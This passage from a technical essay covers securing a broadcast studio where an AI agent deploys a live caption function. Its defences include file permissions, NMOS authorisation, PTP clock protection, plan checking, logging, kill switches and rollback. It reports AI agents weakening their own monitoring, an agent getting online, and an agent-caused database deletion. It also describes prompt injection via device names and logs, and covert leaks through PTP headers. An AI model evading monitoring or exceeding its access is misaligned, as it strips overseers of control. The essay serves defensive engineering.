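Sharing the card itself adds another problem, because in the simplest arrangement functions take turns on the GPU and draw on the same memory. A speech model that uses too much memory can then make the live graphics fail. Some data-centre cards can be partitioned in hardware so that each function gets a fixed share. This would limit the speech model's memory use, but it would not have stopped NVIDIAScape, which attacked the server and not the card.

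A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. But using one usually means losing much of MXL's advantage, since functions in separate virtual machines can't simply open the same memory files. A separate physical server for previews is the safest choice. Its GPU will sit idle for much of the week, but the expense seems justified for code that is two hours old.

Code can also harm other functions on the same server without escaping its container or attacking anything. Kubernetes can cap a container's processor time and memory, but the usual caps don't cover memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves to and from memory. All functions on the server share this bandwidth, and uncompressed video uses a lot of it. One high-definition frame in a common ten-bit format takes about 5.5 megabytes, so at 50 frames a second, each additional copy of the video moves about 276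 megabytes per second.

MXL's buffers can also fill the server's memory, because they are files in a file system that exists only there. If the caption function restarts under a new flow identifier after each crash, it leaves behind a ten-frame buffer of about 55 megabytes every time. An agent that restarts it 200 times in its repair loop would use up 11 gigabytes. MXL's library has a clean-up function that detects flows whose writer has gone, but somebody has to arrange for it to run. The operator should also limit the size of the file system.

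### Who may read and write MXL's shared memory

MXL has no login of its own. According to its *Security Model*, MXL relies on the file permissions of Unix-like operating systems to control which users and groups may open a file. The operator can set these permissions for a whole domain (the base folder) or for a single flow.

MXL's reading component opens flows in read-only mode. A reader and writer normally coordinate through a lock, and taking a conventional lock requires writing to memory. MXL instead uses a mechanism that needs no write access, so the operator can give a container read-only access to the whole folder.

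A hostile caption program could bypass MXL's library, open the files directly and try to write to them. The operating system's kernel will refuse only if the permissions or the read-only setting forbid it. AMWA's *API Requirements*, which covers the control of MXL and comes from the association behind NMOS, assumes that the surrounding environment already has suitable security and leaves the choice of folders to whoever deploys the function.

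Several mistakes are easy to make at that stage because of how MXL stores its files. No published attack appears to have exploited them.

If every container runs as the same user, permissions on individual flows cannot stop one container from accessing another's flows. Running containers as the administrator is worse, because on many servers they bypass ordinary file permissions.

Write access to a domain can let a function replace existing flows as well as add new ones. On Unix-like systems, a program that can create a folder inside another folder can normally also rename the folders already there. The caption function could therefore rename the programme's flow and put its own under the old name. Functions that had already opened the original would keep using it, but any that started later would open the fake. A setting called the sticky bit prevents this, as does a separate domain for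 the caption output.

Each domain contains a small file with its identifier and a label such as "Red Studio", so that functions can recognise the domain wherever it appears in their file system. In the deployment example in AMWA's specification for using NMOS with MXL, each writer has write access to its whole domain, including this file. A faulty writer could therefore relabel the domain unless the file's own permissions prevent it.

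The same specification lets a controller leave out the domain and ask a receiver to find it. The receiver may then search every domain it can access for the requested flow. It must reject any domain it can't access, so the safest way to limit the search is to give it access to few domains. For the caption job, the orchestrator could arrange the folders like this.

| Domain | Contents | Caption function | Preview monitor |
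|---|---|---|---|
| Match input | Copies of the programme video and commentary | Read only | No access |
| Caption output | The captioned picture | Read and write | Read only |
| All others | Live mixer, graphics, embargoed interview | No access | No access |

With read-only access to a flow's folder, MXL readers can't update the file that normally shows when somebody last read the flow. The channel loses one clue about who is watching a feed, but protecting the feed is worth that small loss.

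File permissions also work only within one server. When MXL moves frames between servers by remote direct memory access, the operator has to restrict which machines may read each other's memory. Permissions don't control what a function writes, so a caption function allowed to write to its own flow could fill it with a black picture.

### From registration to a live connection

Under NMOS, the caption function's output reaches the preview monitor in five steps.

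1. The function looks up the address of the registry, the directory of devices, usually through the network's name service.
2. It registers itself, then its signals, its senders and its receivers. It repeats a short "still here" message so that the registry doesn't remove it.
3. A controller reads the registry and finds the function's sender and the monitor's receiver.
4. The controller sends the connection details to the receiver, which holds them as "staged" settings. For ST 2110 these include the stream's network address, and for MXL they are the domain and flow identifiers.
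5. The controller activates the settings, immediately or at a set time, and the receiver starts to take the picture.

A developer can get most of this from a library. NVIDIA's NvNmos, for example, finds the registry, registers the function and passes connection requests to the program, for both ST 2110 and MXL. A new device can therefore register without anyone in the control room noticing.

On an unprotected network, an intruder's program can register as easily as a genuine camera. It can offer a sender called "Programme clean", which a person or an agent might then select. It might also alter or delete the entries of real devices. If it deletes an entry, a picture that is already flowing continues, but the controller can no longer find the device when somebody needs to switch it. An intruder who controls the name service could also direct devices to a false registry.

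An unauthorised connection request is more direct because the intruder doesn't need the registry. A receiver that accepts requests from anyone will stage and activate any connection requested. If that receiver feeds the transmitter, viewers see the intruder's picture immediately.

AMWA has published remedies for both problems. Its BCP-003-01 recommends encrypting control messages with TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. Certificates let a controller confirm that it is talking to the real device. BCP-003-02 and the IS-10 specification separately cover whether a caller may make a particular change, using access tokens that an authorisation server issues and each device checks. BCP-003-03 covers how devices obtain their certificates.

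The best public evidence of how many products support this is from August 2022, when the Joint Task Force on Networked Media tested 74 devices from 35 vendors. JT-NM (2022) found that only 12 per cent, or about nine devices, supported basic secure communication. Two thirds of the registries partly supported it. The control test plan had no separate item for IS-10 authorisation. Vendors chose which products to enter and could skip a test, and adoption may well have grown in the four years since. A buyer should still assume that a device lacks these protections until the vendor demonstrates them.

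Other weaknesses in the equipment make this worse. When the task force scanned broadcast devices in August 2019, it found more than 385 vulnerabilities, and experts who reviewed them raised the share considered critical from 8 to 16 per cent (JT-NM (2020)). The 2022 scan of 93 devices found 601 potential vulnerabilities after the team removed duplicates and unreliable results. The causes included default passwords and remote access without a login, and the task force concluded that the situation had not improved much. More than half of the 93 devices were connected to both the media and the management network, so an intruder who took over one might be able to cross from one network to the other.

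The EBU's *Cybersecurity Recommendation for media vendors' systems, software & services* attributes the low security of connected media devices to habits from before they were connected. The EBU updated the recommendation in March 2025, according to NewscastStudio.

Broadcasters have practical reasons to hesitate. Older devices have little computing power to spare for encryption, a concern that shaped the choice of methods in *Security for Discovery and Connection Management of SMPTE ST 2110 Media Devices* (2019). A certificate that expires during a live match could also lock the crew out of their router. An unprotected receiver was a tolerable risk when only a few engineers had access to the control network, but it is much less tolerable when an agent starts new programs there every evening. For devices that can't check tokens, the channel can block all access except through the orchestrator's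 gateway.

### Why the pictures travel unencrypted

Protecting the control messages doesn't protect the video. An uncompressed stream carries about three gigabits per second, and the sender has to release each packet at a precise moment. Encrypting every packet takes processing power and can add delay. One stream may also go to dozens of receivers, which would all need the key. Designers of ST 2110 facilities have therefore tended to assume that the network is private and that no attacker can connect to it.

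EBU's *Hardening security of SMPTE ST 2110 networks* presents work by Endrit Vorfaj, who demonstrated ways to compromise live streams and found that conventional IT security often can't meet the timing demands of live production. Vorfaj also found that measures designed for broadcasting, such as dividing the network and securing its control protocols, can protect it without harmful delay. These findings support restricting who can reach the streams before trying to encrypt them all.

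MACsec, which encrypts traffic between neighbouring devices, is one option. According to The Broadcast Bridge's *IP Security For Broadcasters*, it handles streams with many receivers and adds very little delay because it runs in the network card. It would protect against someone tapping a cable but not against a hostile caption function, because the function's server is a legitimate member of the network and encrypts the false stream like any other. VSF's *Technical Recommendation TR-10-13* (2024) defines encryption for the streams themselves in IPMX, a related set of specifications, but a studio can use it only if both ends support it.

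A simpler way to block many false streams is for the receiver to request a stream from one particular sender's address. The switches then don't deliver packets that another machine sends under the same stream address. In the 2022 tests, 67 per cent of devices supported such requests. The switches should also hold a list of the machines allowed to send any stream.

Someone who watches only the picture may miss an attack on the network. *Evaluating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in SMPTE ST 2110 Media Networks*, an April 2026 conference paper, describes a laboratory network of Raspberry Pi computers with a sender, receivers, monitors and an attacker. When the attacker flooded the switches and the NMOS registry, packet timing became erratic and the registry became unstable, yet the video often looked almost normal. Raspberry Pis are a poor substitute for studio equipment, so the severity of each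 attack may not carry over to a real studio, but the finding that video can look normal while the network is failing is more likely to apply there.

### One bad clock

Software that sends no video can still disrupt other video on the network through PTP. Devices choose their reference clock by comparing announcements from candidate clocks. In this comparison, a priority number counts for more than clock quality (SMPTE, 2023). A device that announces a low enough number is chosen however bad its clock is, and can then give the wrong time to every device that follows it.

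*Strategies to Protect Time Transfer in ST 2059-2 PTP Networks* warns that PTP is vulnerable to misconfigured and malfunctioning equipment as well as deliberate attacks. A new container with PTP software in its default configuration might compete to become the master clock without anyone intending it.

If half the devices follow a false clock, a mixer may be unable to synchronize its cameras. An attacker can also announce one fictitious clock after another, so that the devices never settle on one.

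There are no public reports of such an attack on a broadcaster, but experiments on mobile phone networks, which also use PTP, show that it can be serious. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which attacks on PTP made a base station fail. According to *TIMESAFE* (2024), the attacks included a false clock that won the election. The researchers also trained a monitoring program that distinguished malicious from normal traffic with over 97.5 per cent accuracy. Because phone networks have different timing requirements, a studio would need to repeat the experiment to learn how long its pictures would last under attack.

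The main defence is a setting that most studio switches already have. In boundary clock mode, a switch gets the time from the reference clock and passes it to its own devices, so they don't exchange timing messages directly with the rest of the network. The engineer sets every port that should never lead to a reference clock to "leader only", so that the switch ignores any device there that announces itself as the reference clock. SMPTE counts this among the most important steps in securing PTP.

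Authenticating the timing messages would be more thorough but harder. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* cites an experiment in which software authentication added at least 70 microseconds of delay. Equipment can correct for a constant delay, but not easily for one that varies.

The caption function can read the time from its server's clock, so it doesn't need to take part in PTP. The orchestrator should block its PTP messages and deny it permission to set the clock. Blocking the messages also helps prevent leaks. SMPTE warns that a program can hide data in the header of a PTP message, so a function with no internet access could slowly leak a password to an accomplice elsewhere on the network.

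### Safe parts, unsafe connections

Even if every function works properly and every request is authorised, the connections can be dangerous in combination. In the caption job, for example, the function takes its video from the mixer's output and sends the captioned picture to preview, which is harmless. The producer likes the captions and selects the captioned picture on the mixer, so the function's output now feeds back into the function through the mixer. No camera is left in the loop, so viewers see the last few frames of the match repeating, with more captions added each time.

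To avoid this, an engineer takes the function's video from an earlier stage of the mixer and uses the final stage to switch between the plain and captioned pictures. Someone looking only at the preview connections would not have seen the need for this.

Overloaded links are another such problem. Suppose the link to the preview server can carry 25 gigabits per second and already carries eight streams of three gigabits per second each. Adding the programme video raises the load from 24 to 27 gigabits per second. The switch then has to drop packets, and unless configured otherwise, it may drop them from any of the nine streams. If it also drops timing messages, the clocks are disrupted too.

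Two connections that each make sense to the person requesting them can together leak private material. For example, an engineer might connect the preview monitor's feed to a recorder that publishes clips on the channel's website. If someone sends an embargoed interview to preview a few days later to check its captions, the recorder could publish it.

The fourth danger is that viewers may miss all or part of an emergency alert. An American station's alert inserter sits between the mixer and the transmitter and interrupts the programme when a warning arrives. If the captioned picture joins the chain after the inserter, viewers watching it won't see the warning. If the function instead adds captions to the inserter's output, they may cover the alert text.

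### Checking a plan before applying it

Broadcasters have long used fixed rules to prevent dangerous connections. Engineers programmed SDI routers at installation to block certain routes. In an example from The Broadcast Bridge, a tape operator can't send a test signal to an outgoing line, but the master control operator can. Such a rule applies to one connection at a time. To catch the problems above, a program has to check the whole network as it would be after the change.

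The orchestrator can represent the network as a graph, with a point for each device or function and an arrow for each connection. When the agent proposes a plan, the checker adds the plan's arrows to a copy of the current graph and checks the result against the channel's rules.

| Rule | How the program checks it | Caption plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | Follow the arrows from each point and see whether any route returns to it | The function reads the mixer output that carries its own captions |
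| No overloaded links | Add up the streams on each link, in each direction | A ninth stream joins the link to the preview server |
| No private feed on a public output | Give each output the strictest label found among its inputs, and repeat along the chain | An embargoed interview reaches the website through preview |
| No route around the alert inserter | Delete the inserter from the copy and see whether any picture can still reach the transmitter | The captioned picture joins the chain after the inserter |

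These are standard calculations that a computer can finish in well under a second for a few hundred devices. The checker doesn't use a language model, so instructions hidden in a device's name can't cause it to make an exception.

The rule on private feeds is the hardest to apply. A program can't tell which of a function's inputs will appear in its output, so it's safest to assume that any of them might. But a vision mixer takes in everything, including cameras whose operators are still chatting before the show, so the rule would always make its output private and the channel could never transmit. The channel must exempt the mixer, where a person chooses the picture, and keep embargoed material off its inputs until release. Intentional loops, such as a return feed that lets a reporter see the programme, also need exceptions. Each exception weakens the checks a little, so an engineer should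 approve it and record the reason.

The graph also has to match the actual network. The registry lists what devices have reported about themselves, and in 2022 only 8 per cent of the tested devices used the standard NMOS form to list the signals their receivers could accept. The checker should query each receiver for its current input and get link capacities and the position of the alert inserter from records that engineers maintain, though the graph will still omit any cable that somebody plugged in by hand.

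A plan that passes a correct check can also fail because of timing. For example, an operator might add a stream to the same link just after the checker has approved the agent's plan, when the link has room for either change but not both. The orchestrator therefore has to process one plan at a time and reject any that it checked against an outdated graph. It also has to check the intermediate states, because a plan that moves three connections one after another may bypass the alert inserter for a second. NMOS lets a controller schedule several changes for the same moment, but a scheduled change can fail. AMWA advises controllers to check the active settings afterwards to confirm that an MXL connection was made.

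Nobody appears to have published a trial of such a checker with an AI agent in a live studio. The calculations are reliable, so the uncertainty is mostly about the records. A channel can test its records by running the checker for a month without letting it block anything, then comparing what it would have blocked with what the engineers know.

### Rehearsing the caption function

A plan that breaks no rule may still put a bad picture on air, so the channel should introduce the caption function to viewers in stages. The same container image has to go through every stage.

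| Stage | What the function receives and where its output goes | What this can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the feed | A copy of tonight's signals, on a server with no route to the live network | Crashes, attempts to reach other machines, growing use of memory | Problems in the real connections |
| Preview | The live signals, with output only to the control-room monitor | Wrong source, late captions, trouble with the commentator's voice | Faults in the route to air |
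| One low-risk channel | The live signals, with output to a small online stream | Faults in encoding and in viewers' players | Problems that appear only on the main chain |
| Air | The live signals, with the captioned picture available at the mixer's final stage | The remaining faults, in front of everyone | Code that waits for a later date or a trigger word |

In the first stage, engineers should restart the function and then the server, in case a bad setting takes effect only after a restart, as happened at TV5Monde. They should also measure packet timing, memory use and the state of the registry, because the Raspberry Pi experiment showed that pictures can look fine while these get worse.

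The online stream is less risky than the main channel, but even a few hundred viewers can record an abusive caption and share it. If the pre-match programme starts at 19:30, the function might run on the stream for 20 minutes before kick-off, which is long enough to find a common fault but not one that takes an hour to develop. A cautious producer would keep the captions on the online stream for the whole first match and offer them on the main channel the following week.

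Staged release is much better at catching mistakes than at catching attacks. Hostile code can behave normally until a live match begins, so the limits on which files and connections the function can use have to remain in place after it has passed every stage.

#### Testing the separation itself

The rehearsal is safe only if its network is separate, and engineers can be wrong about that. A single wrong setting could give the rehearsal server a route to the live network or the internet, and the agent's trial commands could then reach real equipment. Telling the agent in its instructions that "this is only a rehearsal" does not prevent this, and may make the agent less careful if the separation fails.

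Before each rehearsal, a small test program should run in the caption function's place, with the same rights. It tries to reach the NMOS registry, an on-air receiver, the PTP network and an internet address that the channel controls. Every attempt should fail, and a monitor on the receiving side should confirm that nothing arrived. The engineer then runs the program from a machine that has access, to make sure it can detect an open route.

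The test needs repeating because separation can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. SMPTE mentions a laptop that joins two networks because somebody left its Wi-Fi on, and an outside broadcast van that needs access to the studio's network. Where a channel can't isolate a device during a security scan, EBU's *Security Testing Guidelines for Media Companies & Media System Vendors* recommends running fewer checks at once and turning off those that could disrupt a service.

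An older SDI cable is a simple way to bring the live picture into the rehearsal network. It carries signals in only one direction, so the caption function can receive tonight's match but can't send anything back. The channel needs a converter at the rehearsal end, and it can't test the real MXL or ST 2110 connection until the preview stage, when the function first reads the live signals directly.

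## Watching, stopping and recovering

The caption function can pass every stage of its rehearsal and still fail in the second half of the match. The crew then has to notice the failure, protect viewers and find out what happened. They can find out what happened only if someone arranged beforehand to record the right information.

### What to record

Suppose an abusive phrase appears in the Polish captions. A guest's remark may have steered the translator, a library may contain malware, the program may have a bug, or someone may be using a stolen key. The screen looks the same in every case, so to find the cause an engineer has to trace the caption back to the program that drew it, the libraries in that program, the text the agent read while writing the program, and the operator's request.

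| Record | What it holds for the caption job | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The operator's login, exact words and time | Whether anyone asked for this |
| Content read | A copy of each device description, manual page and error report, with its origin | Whether outside text steered the agent |
| Model | Its name, version and standing instructions | Whether the vendor changed it since the last job |
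| Code version | The source, the settings and the container image's fingerprint | Whether the approved version is the one on air |
| Dependencies | The bill of materials and everything the build system downloaded | Whether a compromised package was involved |
| Rights used | Every tool call, the credential behind it and the answer, including refusals | Whether the agent acted, or someone else with its key |
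| Connections made | Sender, receiver, time and what the receiver was showing before | What to restore |

Every record from a job should carry the same job number. Otherwise the engineer has to match entries from several systems by timestamp, which is hard when an agent makes dozens of calls in a minute. The channel also needs a copy of each web page the agent read, because the page may have changed by the next morning.

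The orchestrator, the build system and the gateway in front of the devices should write these records, since they carry out the actions. The agent's own explanation is worth keeping separately, but not as evidence of the cause.

Most studio devices take their time from PTP, so an attack on the clock would also scramble the order of events in the log. The log server should therefore number entries as they arrive and timestamp them from a separate clock.

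The records should be kept on a server for which the agent has no credentials. The server should accept new entries but not let the systems that send them change or delete old ones. It can also make tampering detectable by storing a fingerprint with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every fingerprint from that point on to hide the change. An intruder with full control of the server could do that, so the server should send its latest fingerprint every few minutes to storage outside the channel's network, where the intruder can't replace it.

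OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened safety monitoring during their work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A channel should therefore keep its monitoring software out of the agent's reach and treat missing log records as a warning sign. Gaps are easy to spot if the orchestrator sends the log server a short message every ten seconds, even when idle.

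A log this complete is worth stealing, so the orchestrator should remove known keys from each entry before sending it, and the channel should decide who may read the log and when to delete it. Storage space is a minor concern, since even a two-hour recording of the captioned picture takes only about 900 megabytes at a low quality of one megabit per second.

### Telling an attack from a fault

Most of the signs of an attack also have an ordinary explanation.

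| Sign | Ordinary explanation | What would point to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black or frozen picture | A crashed function or an overloaded link | Unrelated systems, such as the website, fail in the same few minutes |
| Wrong picture | A mislabelled source | The log holds no request for the connection |
| Abusive caption | A misheard word | The text on screen differs from what the translator returned |
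| Devices drift out of sync | A badly designed PTP network | A new reference clock has appeared on a server that should not have one |
| The function contacts an unknown address | A library looking for updates | It tries other addresses after the network blocks the first |
| Log entries stop | A full disk | They stop just before a change on the on-air path |

The cause of a problem is hard to see in the broadcast picture, so the best evidence usually comes from the control plane. Every few seconds, a program can compare the network's actual state with the log and list any connection, container or device that doesn't match a logged job. An unexplained change may come from an intruder or from an engineer who re-patched a receiver in a hurry, so the crew needs a quick way to mark changes as their own.

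Clock problems are particularly weak evidence of an attack. ATIS's *How to Troubleshoot, Commission and Monitor SMPTE ST 2059 PTP Systems* (2026), the outline of a talk on broadcast timing, warns that mistakes in design and commissioning can cause "months or years of unexplained on-air glitches". Staff at a channel with these glitches will struggle to notice another one caused by an attacker. The channel should fix its clock problems before it relies on timing alarms.

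False alarms limit what automatic detection can do. In the simulated ST 2110 network that Mulagada used to test a system of AI agents, metadata alarms had a false-positive rate of 2 to 5 per cent. At that rate, a monitor checking 1,000 harmless events in an evening would raise 20 to 50 false alarms. A crew that has dismissed 30 alarms by half-time may well dismiss a real one. It makes sense to interrupt the crew for only a few signs, such as an unexplained change to an on-air receiver, and to leave the rest for an engineer to read after the match.

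An AI-written diagnosis can also mislead. Tsipursky (2026), in *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live*, imagines an alarm minutes before the evening news. An AI summary confidently attributes it to a PTP clock failure and recommends restarting network equipment, but the monitoring data don't support that diagnosis. Tsipursky advises new engineers to first locate the stage of the signal path that failed, establish what is still on air, and follow the approved escalation procedure. These steps also help against an attacker, who can plant text in the logs to produce a false diagnosis. Restarting equipment can then make an attack worse. At TV5Monde, the sabotage of the encoders was set to take effect when they restarted.

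Switching to the plain picture is the right way to protect viewers whether or not the crew is facing an attack, so the crew can do it before finding out. Whether it was an attack matters later, when somebody proposes putting the captions back on air or restarting a server whose memory holds the only evidence.

### Who watches

Winslow (2026) reports in *QC* that AI has a growing role in broadcast monitoring, quality control and compliance tools. In *The evolving role of streaming engineers in the age of AI*, Nathans-Kelly (2026) reports that streaming engineers are handing monitoring and much decision-making to automated systems, and introduces a panel on where people still need to watch the screens.

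People who work in live production mostly want a person to keep watching when the stakes are high. 4rfv reports that Tim Joyce of Fox Television Stations warned that "mostly right" output can still cause real problems in live broadcasting, and recommended starting with low-risk uses. A panel of suppliers reached a similar position in March 2026. *When Machines Enter the Control Room* (Kehn, 2026) reports that Dan Griffin of the network equipment maker Netgear was happy for software to adjust the microphones in a talk show, but wanted an operator to monitor the system during an emergency broadcast or a major match and step in if necessary. Griffin also said that engineers must verify an AI-assisted network configuration before anyone deploys it.

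On the same panel, Kyle Phillips of the captioning company AI-Media argued for "bounded autonomy", in which software acts only within limits set by people, for example when moving captions out of the way of a graphic. Chuck Davidson of LiveU saw compliance recorders, which broadcasters already use to prove what they transmitted, as a possible safety net for AI. LiveU had bought a maker of such recorders, so Davidson had a commercial interest in promoting them. None of these speakers offered measurements, and nobody seems to have tested how many bad captions or wrong pictures a control-room crew would catch.

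The person watching the captions during the match needs to read Polish. A producer who reads only English can see whether the captions appear on time but not whether they insult somebody. A Polish speaker with the authority to remove the captions is a better safeguard than several engineers who can't read them. If the channel can't find one for the evening, a second system could translate the captions back into English for the producer. That would catch a crude insult but add a few seconds' delay, and it might miss a wrong name.

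A person or a program also has to watch what viewers receive. A monitor on the mixer's output would have shown a normal picture during the Iranian and Geo News takeovers, which apparently happened at the satellite feed. An ordinary receiver in the control room, tuned to the channel, shows the signal after it has passed through the whole route.

### Stopping the agent, its access and its code

"Stop the AI" could mean three different acts. The crew can halt the agent, withdraw its credentials, or take its code off air.

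Halting the agent stops the language model from generating further tool calls. By 20:31, however, the caption function is a separate program on a server, so it will go on drawing captions after the agent has stopped. If the function crashes, Kubernetes will start a new copy to maintain the number the orchestrator specified. A connection change that the agent scheduled earlier can also still take effect, because the receiver stores it.

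Withdrawing the credentials blocks anyone who uses them, including an intruder with a stolen copy, but this too leaves the captions running. It may also take longer than the crew expects, because an NMOS device can check a token's signature and expiry time without asking the authorisation server, and so may accept a withdrawn token until it expires. The gateway should therefore be able to refuse the agent's requests immediately. Someone also has to find any credentials the agent created during the job, then confirm that the old ones no longer work, a check that would have revealed Cline's mistake.

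Only the third act changes what viewers see, and the order of its steps matters. Stopping the container while its picture is on air gives viewers a black or frozen screen, so the operator should first select the plain picture at the mixer. An engineer then disconnects the function's output, cancels any scheduled changes, cuts its network access and leaves the program frozen in place for later examination. To remove the program, the engineer has to tell Kubernetes, the orchestrator, to run no copies, or it will start a replacement.

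Someone alone in the control room should first switch the picture, which takes about a second, then close the gateway to the agent, and finally halt the agent. If the agent is in the middle of a destructive series of commands, closing the gateway may have to come first. A single emergency button could trigger all three steps in the right order, provided its software doesn't depend on the orchestrator.

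#### How fast is fast enough

Some channels delay a live programme by a few seconds so that the crew can stop a swear word from being broadcast. A delay unit holds the finished picture in memory while the crew watches the undelayed version. If they press a button in time, the unit switches to a safe picture before the bad frames reach its output. At 50 frames a second, the unit holds 350 frames for a seven-second delay.

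The few published times for stopping AI agents come from an AI developer's research systems, which have no live audience. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In that time a channel transmits 1,750 frames, five times as many as the delay holds. The 35 seconds don't include the time somebody takes to notice the problem and decide to act.

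Stopping an agent can take much longer than detecting a problem. In September 2026, an alert warned OpenAI staff about an agent in a training run about 12 minutes after the problem began, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Someone acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

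| Event | Time | Frames at 50 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-second transmission delay | 7 seconds | 350 |
| Deletion of PocketOS's database | 9 seconds | 450 |
| OpenAI's limit for halting model output, after the decision | 35 seconds | 1,750 |
| Acknowledgement of the September alert | 3 minutes | 9,000 |
| End of that run, after the alert | About 2.5 hours | About 450,000 |

A broadcaster therefore can't rely on a vendor's stop button to keep a bad picture off the air. The mixer and the delay unit have to do that, and both should work even if the agent, the orchestrator and the internet connection are all down. The delay helps only if the captions are added before the picture reaches the delay unit, and if the Polish speaker can read a caption, decide and press the button within seven seconds. The speaker could do that for an obvious insult, but probably not for a subtle falsehood.

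OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. That is a sound rule for an agent, and a channel can get a similar effect by making the agent's credentials expire every few minutes unless a working monitor renews them. The same rule would be wrong for the on-air path, because a failed monitoring server should never black out the broadcast.

### Getting back to a picture the channel can trust

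#### A fallback the agent cannot reach

The simplest fallback for the match is the plain picture without captions, as long as it travels by another route. An SDI cable can carry it from the mixer to a small changeover switch just before the transmission encoder, and a physical button on the desk can operate the switch. If the mixer is also at risk, the switch needs a second source, such as one wide camera with the stadium sound. Neither source should depend on the orchestrator, the NMOS directory or the agent's network, and both should keep working if the shared clock is lost.

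Automatic changeover is less useful against an attack. Equipment can detect silence, black or a frozen frame, but a false picture that moves and has sound passes all those tests. An attacker may also trigger the changeover to put a compromised backup, such as WRIQ's, on air. The crew needs to see and hear the fallback throughout the programme and be able to override the automatic choice manually.

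A good fallback also makes people more willing to use the stop button. An operator can press it on a suspicion if viewers will lose only their captions, but will wait for certainty if the screen would go black during a penalty.

#### Rolling back code and connections together

Rollback means returning a system to its last known good state. For a caption function, that state includes its settings and video connections as well as its code. Suppose version 5 took its video from the mixer's final output, which was harmless while the captions went only to preview. Before the captions went on air, the agent wrote version 7 and an engineer moved the video input to an earlier stage of the mixer. If somebody restores version 5 with its old settings but leaves the captioned picture available on air, the function can receive its own output as input, and the loop of repeating frames can return.

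Ordinary rollback tools don't restore the state of broadcast equipment. Kubernetes can restore the previous description of a container, but it doesn't record the state of the vision mixer or an NMOS receiver at the time. The orchestrator should therefore save a snapshot before each change, including the image's fingerprint, the settings, all connections to and from the function, and the route to air.

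Restoring it could go like this.

1. Put viewers on the fallback picture.
2. Block all other changes to the same part of the network.
3. Run the snapshot through the connection checker, because other streams may have moved since.
4. Start the old version with its output connected only to preview.
5. Check the captions, the sound and the packet timing, and then let a person put the picture back on air.

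The snapshot should refer to credentials without containing them, because restoring it would otherwise bring back a key that the channel has just withdrawn. An older version may also contain a flaw that a later one fixed, so the engineer has to check why the channel replaced that version.

The harder problem is knowing which saved state is good. At TV5Monde, restoring a backup from the evening before the sabotage would have preserved the intruders' access. The engineer should use the log to find the first unexplained change and choose a snapshot from before it. A rollback cannot recall a leaked feed or a false alert that viewers have already heard.

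#### Rebuilding from trusted copies

If an intruder has had administrator rights on a server, the channel has to rebuild the machine rather than restore one function, because the intruder may have changed the tools that perform the restore. The rebuild has to use copies the intruder could not alter, including the software and settings of servers and switches, the approved packages and container images, and the list of what each receiver feeds. At least one set of copies should be offline, because a single command can erase online copies along with the originals, as happened at PocketOS.

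A sensible recovery order starts with the system that controls logins and the log server, followed by the network switches and the clock. The NMOS directory, the orchestrator and the media functions can come next, and the agent last. The channel should replace all keys together so that no old key stays valid, as one did before both attacks on LiteLLM.

A full rebuild can take weeks, as it did at WHIZ. A channel can estimate how long its own would take by timing the rebuild of one server in the rehearsal network, using only the offline copies. The first attempt will probably reveal a missing password or a licence that needs an internet connection.

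#### Operating by hand

Somebody has to be able to run the programme while the agent is stopped and the system is recovered. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Operators who mostly supervise an automatic system lose practice at the manual work, yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation. A broadcast crew would gradually lose practice in the same way if an agent set up every production.

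*Built to Evolve* (Rahman, 2026), a presentation to broadcast engineers, lists IP networking, PTP timing, cybersecurity and orchestration among the skills they now need. *Is Your Facility AI-Ready?* (Paulsen, 2026) reports that few facilities have a written plan for training staff regularly on their network systems. Paulsen judges that support practices are mostly good enough to keep systems running today, but expects this to change fast.

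Tsipursky recommends drills built around broadcasting, because a general IT exercise may end once the server is running again. A broadcast crew also has to check that the right programme is on air, the sound is in sync, and captions and emergency alerts work. It then has to check the record of which commercials ran, the feeds from outside locations, the streaming output and any partner that redistributes the channel.

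A drill for the caption function could take half an hour in the rehearsal network. Without warning the crew, an engineer plants a false caption and an unexplained connection. The crew must restore the plain picture, block the agent's access, find the connection in the log and bring back an earlier version of the function, while someone times each step. In a second round, the agent offers a convincing but wrong diagnosis. Freelancers should take part too, since one of them may be at the desk during a real incident.

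### Whether the agent should repair faults itself

An agent can read every log at once and act within seconds, even when a small station has nobody on duty. The best figures for using an agent come from Mulagada's work, which SMPTE published in October 2025. In that system, a language model directed specialised agents that tracked metadata, managed packet queues and configured devices, with safeguards that kept a person involved. In tests, the system recovered from 95–98 per cent of configuration errors and cut the median delay by 25–30 per cent compared with handling packets strictly in order of arrival.

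These tests ran on a network simulated with ns-3 and Python programs, using artificial streams that imitated ultra-high-definition video. Such a simulation can show that the method handles the faults its designer included, but not how often a real studio suffers faults that nobody thought to include, such as a mixer that misreports its own settings. It also leaves out an attacker who writes a fault report to provoke a particular repair. Mulagada mentions pilot tests only as a possibility.

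The recovery rate also doesn't cover what the agent does when a repair fails. At rates of 95 to 98 per cent, a channel with 200 configuration errors in a season would have between 4 and 10 left unrepaired. That is tolerable if the agent gives up and calls someone, but much worse if it tries a larger repair each time.

An agent that usually fixes faults faster than an engineer can still be slower on average if its failed repairs cause long outages. Suppose an engineer always needs five minutes to fix a fault, while the agent fixes 95 per cent of faults in ten seconds and makes the rest worse. If each failed repair causes a 30-minute outage, the agent's average is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,800 = 99.5 seconds, about a third of the engineer's 300. If the outage lasts two hours, the agent's average rises to 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 7,200 = 369.5 seconds, which is worse than the engineer's. The two averages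 are equal when the outage lasts about 97 minutes. These numbers are invented, but a channel could collect its own during rehearsals.

The calculation assumes that the fault affects viewers until somebody repairs it. With a working fallback, viewers get the match without captions within seconds, so a fast repair restores the captions only a few minutes sooner. The agent's speed is most valuable to a channel with no fallback, but a failed repair would also hurt that channel most, so it would do better to spend its money on a fallback first.

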